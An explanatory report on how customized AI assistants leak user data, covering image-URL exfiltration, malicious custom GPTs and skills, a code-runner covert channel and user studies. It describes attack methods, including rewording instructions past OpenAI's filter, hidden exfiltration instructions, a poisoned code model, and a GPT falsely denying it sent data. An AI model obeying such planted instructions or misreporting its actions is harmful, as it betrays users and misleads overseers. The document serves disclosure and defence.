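Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI in early April and to Microsoft on 8 April, because Bing Chat had the same weakness. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes a demonstration in which hostile text on a web page made the chatbot send out a summary of the conversation and a secret from elsewhere on the page. The image appeared only after two further exchanges, so the user had already received some normal answers. Microsoft told Rehberger on 15 June that it had fixed the problem. OpenAI did not start restricting such images until December.

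### Custom instructions and a custom GPT

The early attacks relied on hostile text that the user happened to paste or open. Later in 2023, Rehberger showed that a leak could last much longer if it used ChatGPT's new custom instructions, a setting where users write preferences that apply to all their conversations. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the setting contained an instruction to end every answer with an image whose address summarized the user's message and ChatGPT's reply, so the leak recurred at every turn.

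This instruction was always on, but it was in the user's own account, so an attacker first needed a way to change the setting. Rehberger compared the attack to a trick used by email intruders, who need to break into an account only once because they set up a rule that forwards all future mail.

An attacker who builds a custom GPT writes its instructions, and so doesn't need access to the user's account. In November 2023, soon after OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, Rehberger built one that offered to play tic-tac-toe. Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents* describes how it first asked for personal information, such as an email address and a password, supposedly to improve the game, and then sent what the user typed to an outside server through a hidden image.

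OpenAI's automatic check blocked the first version, whose instructions contained words such as "steal" and "malicious", but accepted a reworded one. Rehberger shared the GPT only by link, to keep it out of OpenAI's store.

Rehberger reported the GPT to OpenAI on 13 November 2023. OpenAI closed the report two days later as "Not Applicable" and did not answer two further inquiries. Rehberger published the demonstration on 12 December, according to SecurityWeek.

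The game used two methods of theft. It asked for a password, which is ordinary deception, and a careful user would refuse to give one to a tic-tac-toe game. It also leaked conversation data through an image. That method would also have worked in an application with a good reason to ask personal questions, such as a tax adviser or a counsellor, where users would have much less cause for suspicion. Rehberger's demonstration, like most others of this leak, was a single example without a success rate.

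### OpenAI's first mitigation

Within days of that publication, Rehberger gave a live demonstration with a consenting participant, and the server still received the details of the conversation. The next day, ChatGPT's web version had begun sending an image's address to an OpenAI service before displaying the image. The service reported whether the address was safe, and if it wasn't, the browser did not contact the outside server.

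Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* called this a step in the right direction but listed weaknesses: the iPhone app lacked the check, some images from unknown websites still loaded, and OpenAI had not published the rule behind the check. On 21 December, Simon Willison (2023) called the fix "a bit weird" because OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside servers. By then, about eight months had passed since the first report.

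### What each defence stops

The main defences restrict what the chat window may load or help the user judge a link. None of them has to recognize a hostile instruction, so they work the same way whether the instruction comes from a web page or from the builder.

| Defence | Example | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying no outside images | Gemini | Automatic image requests to outside servers | Links |
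| Allowing only approved image servers | Bing Chat from 2023 | Image requests to all other servers | Links, and approved servers that outsiders can use |
| Checking each address before loading it | ChatGPT | Requests to new addresses that the model has composed | Images at addresses that are already public |
| Showing a link's full destination | ChatGPT's link warning | Misleading link labels | Users who click anyway |

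The first and simplest defence is to block images from outside sources, which Google states Gemini does by identifying their addresses. Gemini also checks links for suspicious destinations. Blocking outside images means that harmless answers, such as one about a building or a plant, cannot show pictures from the web either.

An application can allow images only from a list of approved servers instead of blocking them all. After Microsoft's fix, Bing Chat could still show pictures it had generated, because these came from a few Microsoft servers on the list. This protects users' data only if an attacker cannot collect what is sent to any of the approved servers.

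OpenAI considered a list of well-known websites too crude for ChatGPT because listed sites can forward visitors elsewhere, and because strict lists would produce frequent false alarms and teach people to click through warnings. ChatGPT instead checks whether the exact address is in OpenAI's index of public addresses. The software that builds this index has no access to users' conversations, so an address that the model has just composed from a tenant's message will not be in it, and ChatGPT should not load that address automatically.

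When ChatGPT cannot verify a link, it may show the address with a warning that the link may share information from the conversation, and let the user copy or open it. The warning is more useful than the address alone because many harmless addresses contain long strings of letters and numbers, and users may not recognize their own data among them. OpenAI also says that when it detects that information from a conversation would go to an outside party, it either shows the user that information and asks for consent, or blocks the transfer.

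These safeguards have had gaps, both because researchers found ways around them and because vendors had not applied them everywhere.

### Where things stand in 2026

OpenAI strengthened its address check around August 2025. Rehberger, who had reported the original problem, reviewed the new version in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* and called it a significant improvement that made attacks more complex but did not end them. In Rehberger's view, the remaining practical risk was that some OpenAI developers might not know about the check and leave it out of their products. The earlier check had been missing from the iPhone and Mac apps.

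Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, had gained plugins for everyday tasks, including email. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes a test in which a user asked Codex to review their inbox and one of the emails contained hostile text. Codex then produced an image address that contained the full text of other emails, including legal correspondence and financial plans. Displaying the image sent that text to the attacker, without any further action by the user. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by the time the account appeared on 21 May.

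The attacker in that test was an outsider who sent an email. With a hostile builder, too, the amount of data at risk depends on what the assistant can read. The tic-tac-toe GPT could send only what users typed, but a customized application connected to a mailbox could send information the user never mentioned.

Loading an image can reveal information about the user even if the image's address contains no conversation data. In *ChatGPhish*, researchers from the security company Permiso planted text in web pages and asked ChatGPT to summarize them. The summaries included images from an outside server, which the browser loaded each time it displayed the answer. The server received the user's IP address (which identifies an internet connection), the type of browser and the time. Permiso notes that this could confirm that a particular person had read a particular page. This is much less harmful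 than leaking a conversation, and a check for private data in the address is not designed to prevent it.

Permiso sent its first report on 29 April 2026. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the problem. A more detailed report on 1 May was first marked "Not Applicable" and later marked as a duplicate of an earlier one.

Users who handle sensitive data can now turn on Lockdown Mode for stricter protection, which limits ChatGPT's outside connections. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT may not then display images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web, and it can read only stored copies of web pages. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* notes that this removes much of what makes ChatGPT useful as an agent. The setting does not change Codex's network access.

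OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode to protect against prompt injection but does not promise that it prevents every leak. The security company Check Point found a flaw in how the desktop app previews web code that let chats leak without any user action, even with Lockdown Mode on. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction*. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported it in November.

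The security company Checkmarx reported that Microsoft had not committed to fixing a data leak through rendered images in Copilot Chat, because Microsoft did not consider it a vulnerability.

### A leak through the developer's logs

An application can block a harmful answer and still leak data if someone later opens the answer in another program that displays images. In PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs*, that program was OpenAI's log viewer, which developers use to examine what their applications have done.

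PromptArmor built a mock version of the applications banks use to verify customers' identities. It combined a customer's documents with information from other sources, including a web page with hostile text. When a bank employee asked about the customer, the model produced an image address containing the customer's personal data. A second model flagged the answer and the application blocked it, so the employee's browser never loaded the image.

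The block gave the developer a reason to investigate. When they opened the conversation in the log viewer, the viewer displayed the stored answer with its formatting and loaded the image. This sent the customer's data, including passport details and credit history, to the attacker.

Removing images from answers or displaying answers as plain text would not have prevented this. Both measures protect the application's own window, but the original answer remains in the log. PromptArmor notes that a user's "thumbs down" on a strange or empty answer can also lead a developer to open the log. It found the same weakness in several of OpenAI's preview windows for testing applications.

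PromptArmor sent its report on 17 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that receives vulnerability reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd closed it on 4 December as not applicable. OpenAI had not seen the report until PromptArmor published its findings. OpenAI reopened the case on 22 January 2026, confirmed the vulnerability and said a fix was under way. In July 2026, PromptArmor's page still did not record a completed fix.

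The hostile text in this test came from a web page, but the log viewer displayed whatever the model had written, so an instruction in the system prompt could presumably have had the same effect. This matters even for firms that buy a customized application and never show its output to anyone. The housing company's sorting software uses only the label, so an added image would never load there, but it could load when one of the company's developers opened the log to find out why a fire report had gone into the wrong queue.

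### What people could see and what remained

The researchers did not test whether ordinary users would notice these leaks. The table shows what users could have noticed and what an investigator could later have found in the stored conversation.

| Case | Visible at the time | Left in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Text pasted from a hostile website | The added instruction, if the user read the text before sending it | The instruction in the user's message and the image's address in the answer |
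| Altered custom instructions | Normal answers, and the instruction if the user opened the settings | An image address in every answer |
| Tic-tac-toe GPT | Requests for personal details | The user's replies and the image addresses, but not the builder's instructions |
| Leak through Codex | A review of the inbox that did not show the emails' contents | An image address containing other emails |
| Page summaries tested by Permiso | A false account notice with a link or an image | The notice, with an image that loaded again at each viewing |
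| Log viewer | For the employee, a blocked answer; for the developer, its log entry | The blocked answer with the image's address |

Samoilenko mentioned that a user might also notice the addition as it appeared if ChatGPT was busy and wrote its answer slowly. Rehberger's recording of the custom instructions attack shows how easy such an addition is to miss. Rehberger asked readers, who already knew about the leak, whether they could spot ChatGPT sending the data.

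The image's address is the best evidence because it shows where the data went and, unless the model disguised the data, what was sent. The chat window displays the image instead of its address, so an investigator has to read the unformatted answer. This has to be done in a program that does not load images, because loading the image would send the data again. Someone who copies only the visible words into another chatbot for a second opinion leaves out the address, which is the only part of the answer that would reveal the leak.

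## Conversation data leaked through tool calls and code execution

Tool calls send details of a user's request to an outside service, which needs them to act on the request. For example, when a tenant tells a housing company's assistant that the heating in flat 12 has failed, the assistant sends the flat number and the fault to a contractor's booking system, which returns an available appointment. A malicious developer can use the same kind of connection to collect the rest of the conversation.

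### What an approved call sends

An action connects a custom GPT to an outside service. According to OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs*, the builder specifies how the GPT logs in to the service and lists the server to call, the operations it offers and the information each operation requires. During a conversation, the model determines when to call the service and fills in that information from what the user has written. Normally, ChatGPT then shows the user the destination and the data in an approval dialog, and sends nothing until the user agrees.

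A single approved request can hold just under 100,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*. That is roughly 16,000 words, more than most conversations contain.

The builder also influences how often the dialog appears, by labelling each operation as "consequential" or not:

| Builder's label | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|
| Consequential | Asks every time |
| Not consequential | Offers an "always allow" button |
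| No label | Offers the button for operations that only fetch information, and asks every time for others |

OpenAI's example of a consequential operation is booking and paying for a hotel room. The labels help an honest builder protect users from expensive mistakes, but they are weak protection against a dishonest builder because the builder writes them.

Users can also turn the dialog off. Each GPT has a privacy setting that defaults to "Ask" and can be switched to "Always allow", according to one person in *The requested action requires approval*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. When a fault left some GPTs stuck waiting for approval, OpenAI suggested "Always allow" as a workaround. A user who followed that advice and didn't change the setting back would have seen no dialog for later calls.

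OpenAI advises builders not to encourage a GPT to use an action when the user hasn't asked for that kind of service, and not to prescribe triggers for the action. A hidden instruction to forward every message would go against this advice, but OpenAI presents it only as good practice. Public GPTs with actions must link to a privacy policy, but OpenAI does not audit what the outside services do with the data.

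### The counsellor that forwarded messages

Antebi and colleagues built a counselling GPT and published a conversation in which a user asked it to talk privately. The GPT appeared to agree, then used an action to send the user's message to an outside server, which stored it in the attacker's database.

A permission request did appear. The researchers expected few users to open it, but this has not been tested. Someone who has just asked for privacy may read such a request more carefully than most. Still, a counselling service could plausibly need to save notes, and the dialog does not show what the server's owner intends to do with them.

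Antebi and colleagues suggested showing users exactly what each call sends, and scanning calls for personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers. Such a scan would miss much of what people tell a counsellor, since a message about a failing marriage may contain neither. ChatGPT's review of the transcript missed both this theft and the false login link.

The destination ChatGPT displays can also mislead users. In *Opening A Pandora's Box*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) built a GPT that contacted a page they had chosen on GitHub, where anyone can publish material. ChatGPT displayed only the site's name, which users trusted, so they could not see which page the GPT contacted.

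### The tax form that nobody altered

Tao and colleagues at Purdue University also describe a GPT that fixes the grammar in a user's tax form but changes the social security number to a wrong one and secretly sends the private data to an outsider. This GPT was only an illustration, though they tested some of its parts separately with harmless content.

In one test, a GPT meant to check the grammar of an email added an insult about the user's boss. In another, a GPT wrote a test sentence to a file in its code runner, the isolated computer on which ChatGPT runs programs. The researchers used this to simulate copying tax data.

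Even a real copy of the data would not have reached the builder this way, because ChatGPT gave each user a separate virtual machine. When the researchers had a GPT create a file and then looked for it from a different account, the file was not there. A builder trying to steal the data would still have needed a way to get it out of the code runner.

Altering the form would also make the theft easier to discover, because the user or the tax office may notice a wrong social security number. A GPT that only copies the data still returns a correct form.

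### A leak with no dialog

In *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026), the security company Check Point later reported that programs in the code runner could send data to an outside server. OpenAI had blocked them from contacting the internet directly, but they could still send data through a network function it had overlooked.

Check Point built a "personal doctor" GPT to demonstrate the leak. The user described some symptoms, uploaded a PDF of lab results that included the patient's name, and asked for help interpreting the results. The GPT gave a medical assessment, and the attacker's server received both the assessment and the patient's name. ChatGPT showed no approval dialog or warning.

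When the user asked whether the uploaded data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT confidently denied it and said the file was only in a secure internal location. Check Point does not report that the builder had told the GPT to lie. It attributes the missing warning to the model's assumption that the code runner could not send data out, which kept the model from recognizing the transfer. The same assumption could explain the denial. A model's answer to such a question depends on its context and its assumptions about its tools, and ChatGPT had no record of the network traffic.

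The attack also worked in an ordinary chat if the user pasted in a single malicious prompt, after which each new message could leak. Check Point suggests that attackers could advertise such prompts as productivity tips or as a way to unlock paid features, which would give users a reason to accept long, strange-looking text. An attacker who builds a custom GPT does not need this deception because the instructions are already in it.

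The connection worked in both directions, so an attacker could send commands to the code runner and receive the results. Neither the commands nor the results appeared in the chat or went through the model's safety checks. This gave the attacker control of the temporary machine that ChatGPT used for the conversation, but not of the user's own computer.

Check Point reported the flaw to OpenAI, which said it had already identified the underlying problem. OpenAI had fully deployed a fix by 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before the publication. The published cases are demonstrations by researchers and don't include success rates. Check Point names no real victims.

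### Why a summary can be worth more than the conversation

The personal doctor GPT sent a name and a probable illness rather than the whole laboratory report. A page of blood values means little to most thieves, but they could sell a name paired with a probable illness or use it for blackmail. The model had interpreted the data and combined the name in the document with a conclusion that the user had never written down.

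Summaries are also much easier to handle in bulk. Suppose 10,000 people each give an application 3,000 words of documents and messages:

full text: 10,000 × 3,000 = 30,000,000 words

summaries of 30 words each: 10,000 × 30 = 300,000 words

The attacker has one hundredth as much to transmit and read, and can ask the model to put the most valuable facts first. Check Point's other examples are financial conclusions and the main points of contracts. A short message can also be sent over a low-bandwidth connection, and a filter that searches outgoing data for the user's exact words may miss a summary.

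The attacker depends on the model's judgement. If the model's assessment is wrong, the attacker receives a false diagnosis, although it could still embarrass the patient. An attacker who wants a password or an account number needs the exact text rather than an assessment.

### Skills that sent data out

The attacks on custom GPTs were researchers' demonstrations, but hostile skills have appeared in public collections. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected skills from two community registries in January 2026. (This is a different team from the one that tested Cursor and Copilot.) They ran suspicious skills in isolated containers with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what the skills did. They classified a skill as malicious only if two reviewers independently judged it to be.

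One of the confirmed skills helped an agent write email. Its instructions made the agent add an outsider as a hidden recipient of outgoing messages and told it not to ask the user or mention it. The agent sent the copies through the user's own email, so it did not need a suspicious connection. The leak also affected the people the user was writing to, who may never have used an AI agent.

Another skill copied a legitimate one for making presentations and added three lines to the original 484. Those lines made the agent upload the user's files to an outside server under the pretext of a backup. Someone who compared the two versions could have found the addition quickly, but someone reading only the copy would have had to notice three ordinary-looking lines among hundreds.

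A third skill routed all of a coding assistant's requests through the attacker's server and substituted another model. The attacker would then receive every prompt, piece of code and business document in those requests, even if the skill never selected specific data to steal.

One publisher produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills, each imitating a different brand. All 85 contained an assurance that users' credentials would not leave the machine, but had the agent download and run a program from an outside server. The attacker wrote the assurance, as with the counsellor's apparent agreement to a private talk.

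Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the security problems in the skills' written instructions rather than their code. That one publisher's habits partly explain the figure, but a scanner that examines only code is still not enough. The registries removed all 157 skills. The study does not establish how many people had installed them or lost data.

Cisco researchers Chang, Narajala and Habler ran a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" in the AI agent OpenClaw. They found that it told the agent to send data to a server controlled by the skill's author, without the user's knowledge. They called it functionally malware, a description of its behavior that does not establish whether its author was a criminal or was testing the marketplace's security.

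A larger campaign followed in July 2026. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) cites a report by the security company Zenity on skills that collected developers' credentials for cloud services, software packages and company projects. The hosting platforms removed the skills within twelve hours after Zenity notified them, but copies remained on other sites and on the computers of people who had already installed them.

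Such thefts may leave little evidence. In a demonstration by the security company Mitiga, also cited by Li and colleagues, a skill took a project's complete source code in four exchanges with the user, and the audit log stayed empty. After an image leak, by contrast, an investigator can look for the address in the stored answer.

### One approval for many actions

An approval dialog for a GPT's action concerns a particular call. Installing a skill can authorize far more. Li and colleagues call the difference between what the user thinks they have approved and what the skill can do the "consent gap". Let D be the set of actions that a skill declares and A the set of all actions the agent can perform. Then:

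consent gap = A \ D (every action in A that is not in D)

If a skill is described as merging PDF files, D includes reading some PDFs and writing a new one. The agent may also be able to read the user's other documents and contact outside servers. Those actions are in the gap, and nothing in the common format for skills prevents the skill from requesting them.

The approval also carries over to later sessions, and under the common format it still applies if the author changes the instructions after installation. Some platforms add protections. OpenAI, for example, checks skills again when they change. Claude Code can isolate an agent from files and the network, and it applies the tool limits that a skill declares. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not apply those limits, so a skill that is restricted in Claude Code may not be restricted in an agent built with the SDK.

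Removing the skill does not always end the problem, because it may have written new instructions into files that the agent reads at the start of every session.

Skills can include scripts, and the model may have as little information about a leak from a script as ChatGPT had in the personal doctor case. When an agent runs a script, normally only the script's output enters the model's context. If the script converts a document and also uploads it somewhere, that output may be only a message that the conversion succeeded.

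Tools that run on someone else's server can collect data without such a script if they get the agent to send them more than they need. *ContextLeak* (2026) studies tools with names and descriptions written to make an agent call them and send its context, whatever the user has asked for. That context can include the user's request, earlier messages and the list of other installed tools. The attacker has to know which agent the victim uses, but not which model the agent runs on.

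*MalTool* (2026) distinguishes the data an agent passes to a tool from the data the tool can fetch itself. An agent may pass along the user's prompts and a record of its own steps, which the tool can send out immediately or save for later. A tool with access to local files can also take stored memories, documents and login details.

### What access to email, files and accounts adds

Custom GPTs have fairly little to leak. According to OpenAI, they do not use saved memories, custom instructions or earlier conversations, so each conversation starts fresh. The personal doctor GPT could send a patient's name because the user had uploaded it. Connected accounts, like the mailbox in the Codex leak, remove much of this limit:

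| What the assistant can read | What a leak can include |
|---|---|
| The current conversation | The user's messages and the model's conclusions |
| Uploaded files | Details the user never mentioned, such as a name on a laboratory report |
| Saved memories | Facts from conversations on other subjects |
| A mailbox or company files | Other people's letters, contracts and personal data |
| A programmer's computer | Source code, and passwords or keys that open further systems |

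Suppose an employee of the housing company connects an assistant to the office mailbox and asks for a summary of this week's repair requests. The mailbox also holds letters about unpaid rent, illnesses and disputes between neighbours. A hidden instruction could make the assistant search for those letters too. The employee has typed nothing private, and the tenants don't know that an assistant can read their letters.

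An application can leak data only if it can both read the data and send it out. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes an attack that retrieves a user's stored information and sends it out disguised as an ordinary search. The attacker in that paper trains a backdoor into the model, but a hidden instruction could use the same access and outbound connection just as well.

OpenAI's rules allowed a custom GPT to use either apps, which connect to a user's accounts on services such as Google Drive, or actions, which can contact a server of the builder's choice, but not both at once. A GPT that read a user's mailbox through an app therefore could not also use an action to send the contents to its builder. The rule did not block every way of sending data out, and the flaw in the code runner would have bypassed it.

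Actions will disappear along with custom GPTs, although some exempted workspaces can keep using both until 11 February 2027. Actions do not transfer automatically to plugins, so builders have to replace them. OpenAI lets a plugin combine instructions with several apps, which in a workspace can include apps created to connect to other outside services. A single plugin can therefore combine access to private data with a connection to a builder's server, though each app still needs its own authorization.

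Approvals for apps work differently from those for actions. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, users may be able to choose whether ChatGPT always asks, reads without asking, takes low-risk actions without asking or, for some apps, does everything without asking. Actions that may need extra review include sending an email and sharing health information. ChatGPT may refuse some requests instead of showing a dialog. These checks should make it harder for a builder to pass off a risky transfer as a harmless one.

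Letting an application read data without asking the user still carries some risk. Reading a mailbox brings its contents into the conversation, where a hidden instruction can make the model use them in a later call. A search also sends its terms to whoever runs the searched service. If the terms include a tenant's name and illness, the operator receives both, even if the search finds nothing.

Users who stop trusting an app need to disconnect the account linked to it, and sometimes also unlink that account on the other service's website. Tightening the app's permissions does not disconnect the account or withdraw access already granted.

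## What users notice

Whether users catch a hidden instruction depends on whether anything unusual appears at the time, whether a careful person could check the result, and whether a trace remains afterwards. A payload that is very hard to see can still leave good evidence, as a leak through an invisible image does.

| Payload | Anything unusual at the time? | Possible check | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
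| False label or fact | No | Do the task again, or look the fact up | The answer, with nothing to mark it as false |
| Steered recommendation | Rarely | Compare all the options | The advice, but not the options it left out |
| Advertisement or link | The added words | Read the link's address | The words and the address |
| Insecure code | No, if the program works | Review or scan the code | The code |
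| Leak through an image | Usually nothing | Read the unformatted answer | The image's address |
| Leak through an approved tool call | An approval dialog | Read the data before agreeing | A copy on the builder's server, which the user cannot see |
| Leak through the code runner | Nothing | None that is practical | Little or nothing in the chat |

The table describes what people could do, but experiments suggest they do much less. In the study by Salvi and colleagues, for example, most book buyers did not notice that the chatbot was pushing sponsored titles. Other researchers have tested what people notice when a chatbot asks for personal details, an assistant suggests insecure code, or an agent works against them.

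### Chatbots that ask for personal information

If an application's builder runs the chat window, the application can collect private data by asking users for it. Because the questions are visible, this is a good test of whether users recognize a payload when they see it.

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 502 participants. The researchers built twelve chatbots by combining four system prompts with three open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B). Each participant talked to one chatbot about any subject and then rated the experience. Between 40 and 45 people used each chatbot. Participants learned only afterwards that the study was about disclosing personal information.

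The harmless chatbots had an ordinary system prompt. The direct ones asked openly for personal details in every exchange. The user-benefit ones had instructions to help first and ask afterwards. The reciprocal ones also helped and asked, but added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality. These instructions were always active.

Software counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories. On a sample of 60 conversations, its results agreed well with a researcher's coding (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

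| Chatbot | Personal details collected | Conversations in which users expressed discomfort | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Close to none | Not reported | 3 |
| Direct | Most | 33.6% | 16 |
| User-benefit | About as many as direct | 19% | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Fewer than these two, but more than harmless | None | 4 |

Zhan and colleagues predicted that the user-benefit chatbots would collect the most personal information, but the amount they collected did not differ significantly from the amount the direct chatbots collected. One likely reason is that 54.1% of the direct chatbots also answered the user's request before asking for details, without being told to. All the other differences in the amount collected were significant. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often their income or health conditions.

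The reciprocal chatbots collected less information than the other two malicious types, but Zhan and colleagues call them the clear winner because of how participants perceived them. Participants rated the direct and user-benefit chatbots as riskier for privacy and their questions as excessive, less relevant and less justified. The reciprocal chatbots' ratings for relevance, justification and trust did not differ significantly from those of the harmless chatbots. All the malicious chatbots asked for personal details about equally often, so the way they asked probably made the difference. One user of a direct chatbot felt interrogated, while a user of a reciprocal one compared it to chatting with a friend. A few people found the reciprocal chatbot's stories inauthentic.

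Participants who became uneasy often kept talking but gave false answers. Zhan and colleagues confirmed 40 such cases by comparing what people told the chatbot with what they had told the recruitment service. Only four involved a reciprocal chatbot. The count of details includes false ones, so the direct and user-benefit chatbots may have a smaller lead in true information than the count suggests, or no lead at all.

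Users of the largest model disclosed significantly more information than users of the two smaller ones. They were more likely to say that it asked for too much, but they did not rate it as riskier or less trustworthy. Mistral's questions often stopped after the first few exchanges.

For comparison, the researchers gave 50 other people a form that promised a more personal chat in return for their details. Only 24% entered anything, and the three people who completed every field all gave false information. More than 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed something. The form showed all its questions at once and stressed that answering was optional, which may explain part of the gap.

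The trial covered a single conversation on a university's website, where people may have been more trusting than usual. But it is one of the few studies of what users notice that tested system prompts directly, and its participants could read every question. Many recognized that the questioning was excessive, but a friendly tone left participants little reason for suspicion.

### Programmers and planted flaws

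Users can also see an insecure line of code, though only a trained reader can recognize it as insecure. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether professionals recognize such code. They divided 30 software developers from three companies, 12 of them security specialists, into three equal groups. One group had no AI assistant. Another had a completion tool, which suggests the rest of a line the programmer has begun. The third had a generation tool, which writes a piece of code from a description.

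The researchers had poisoned the model itself rather than a prompt, training it to suggest insecure code when a request contained certain ordinary programming terms. The tasks naturally led participants to use these terms. Participants had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database and look up the internet address of a website. The table shows how many participants had each flaw in their code. The figures in brackets count only those who got the flaw from the poisoned suggestion.

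| Flaw in the finished code | No assistant | Completion tool | Generation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key that never changes | 44.4% | 80% (40%) | 100% (90%) |
| Weak encryption method | 11.1% | 30% (30%) | 80% (80%) |
| Database open to SQL injection | 90% | 80% (30%) | 90% (90%) |
| Attackers can run their own commands | 20% | 50% (30%) | 70% (70%) |

The database task shows why the group without an assistant matters. Nine in ten participants accepted the planted flaw from the generation tool, but nine in ten of those working alone made the same kind of mistake. On the other measures, the generation tool's users had flaws more often than people without an assistant:

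fixed key: 100 − 44.4 = 55.6 points

weak method: 80 − 11.1 = 68.9 points

attackers' commands: 70 − 20 = 50 points

Each group had ten people, so one person changes a result by 10 percentage points. The experiment also had no group with an honest assistant, so these differences combine the effect of the poisoning with the effect of relying on any assistant.

Most of the ten users of the generation tool skimmed the suggested code, checked that it worked and submitted it. Four of the ten were not confident that they understood the code. The completion tool did less damage, largely because its users began by searching the web, found complete examples there and often ignored the tool's suggestions.

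Security specialists did not do reliably better than other developers. None of the eight who had an assistant used a secure encryption key. With the generation tool, two of the four specialists prevented attackers from running commands, compared with one of the six other developers. When Oh and colleagues asked them afterwards, most specialists knew about the dangers, and some had guessed that the tasks were about security. They said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. One repaired two of the planted flaws but ran short of time and accepted the fixed key.

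Programmers who know that code contains a flaw may still fail to find it. In a survey by the same team, 238 people, mostly computer science students, tried to identify the faulty lines in two pieces of insecure code. Only 20 of them (8.4%) succeeded with both. Only 12.2% of respondents said they usually trusted code from generation tools, whereas the developers in the laboratory readily accepted it. Those who explained their distrust mostly worried that the code would not work, and only three mentioned security.

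A programmer sees the same insecure line whether it comes from a poisoned model or a hidden instruction, so the results on noticing should largely apply to customized assistants, though the rate at which an assistant produces such lines may differ. The tool was also much simpler than current assistants, which explain their work. An explanation could expose a flaw or make the programmer more confident in the flawed code.

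In a more recent study, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers worked on security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, which nobody had poisoned. They knew that the researchers would assess security, but none of them wrote fully secure code in either condition, and many did not realize that their finished programs were insecure. Because such flaws are common without any sabotage, even a programmer who finds one that a dishonest builder planted will probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

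### Agents that work against the user

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied a wider range of tasks with 303 people, most of whom used AI often. Each participant completed three of nine tasks with an AI agent, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or planning a trip. The researchers had compromised every agent through a document it read, its memory or one of its tools. Like users of an application with harmful hidden instructions, the participants trusted an assistant that was working against them, although none of the attacks came from a builder's system prompt.

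Afterwards, participants answered a neutral question about whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. The researchers counted "unsure" as noticing. Even so, the rate was only 8.6% among people who had seen a general disclaimer at the start, and just 2.7% correctly described the attack. Only 24% had noticed the disclaimer itself. When the travel agent inflated a competitor's price to favour another company, 7.9% noticed. Confidence made little difference: 8.9% of those who felt sure they could spot AI problems noticed an attack, compared with 8.0% of the less confident. (The paper's table assigns these two figures the other way round from its text, but the difference is not significant either way.)

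In one task, the agent recommended a malicious software package, and none of the IT professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of general users. Li and colleagues conclude that expertise can make people more vulnerable because specialists judge the quality of the work and take the process behind it for granted. The evidence for this is thin. Across all tasks with the disclaimer, the detection rates were 6.8% for professionals and 9.6% for others, and a gap that small could easily be chance. The results agree with Oh and colleagues' finding only in that expertise does not reliably protect users.

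Stronger warnings helped users notice the attack. A reminder beside every answer raised the rate to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the user raised it to 25.0%. The alert worked best where the user could check the result quickly. In the web search task, the rate rose from 9.8% to 50%, but in the email task it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Some people who missed the attack trusted the agent more because of the warnings, which they took as a sign of a well-protected system.

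The size of this improvement is uncertain. Li and colleagues give inconsistent sizes for the three warning groups, about 100 members each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. The alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so a real platform could offer it only if it could detect the attack, which is the main difficulty with a well-hidden payload.

### Asking the application

A suspicious user can ask the application whether it has hidden instructions or has sent data anywhere. The answer can be useful, as when Grok printed the instruction to ignore certain sources, but a "no" is very weak evidence. The personal doctor GPT built by Check Point Research answered that it had not sent the user's data while a server was receiving it.

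Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applications are hostile, that 90 of those deny it, and that all 900 honest ones truthfully deny it too. The chance that an application is hostile after a denial is then:

90 ÷ (90 + 900) = 9.1%

The figure was 10% before the user asked, so the denial barely changed it. The model that answers is also following the builder's instructions, which can tell it what to say.

### Reviewing the conversation or the configuration

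A separate application is better at judging a customized one because its system prompt doesn't contain the builder's instructions. In the tests by Antebi and colleagues described earlier, ordinary ChatGPT recognized all seven malicious GPTs from their configurations. When given conversation transcripts instead, it recognized the five coding attacks but missed both cases of information theft.

Transcripts and configurations give a reviewer different evidence. Insecure code is harmful as written, so a reviewer can see it in the transcript. A counsellor's sympathetic reply looks harmless unless the reviewer also knows that an action forwards the user's messages. A transcript also covers only what has already happened, so if the user never met the trigger, it will contain nothing harmful even though the trigger is in the configuration.

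Antebi and colleagues did not include honest GPTs in these tests, so the results do not measure false alarms. They also did not test false labels or steered recommendations. A reviewer might catch a false fact from its own knowledge, but a transcript does not show which flights or books the application left out.

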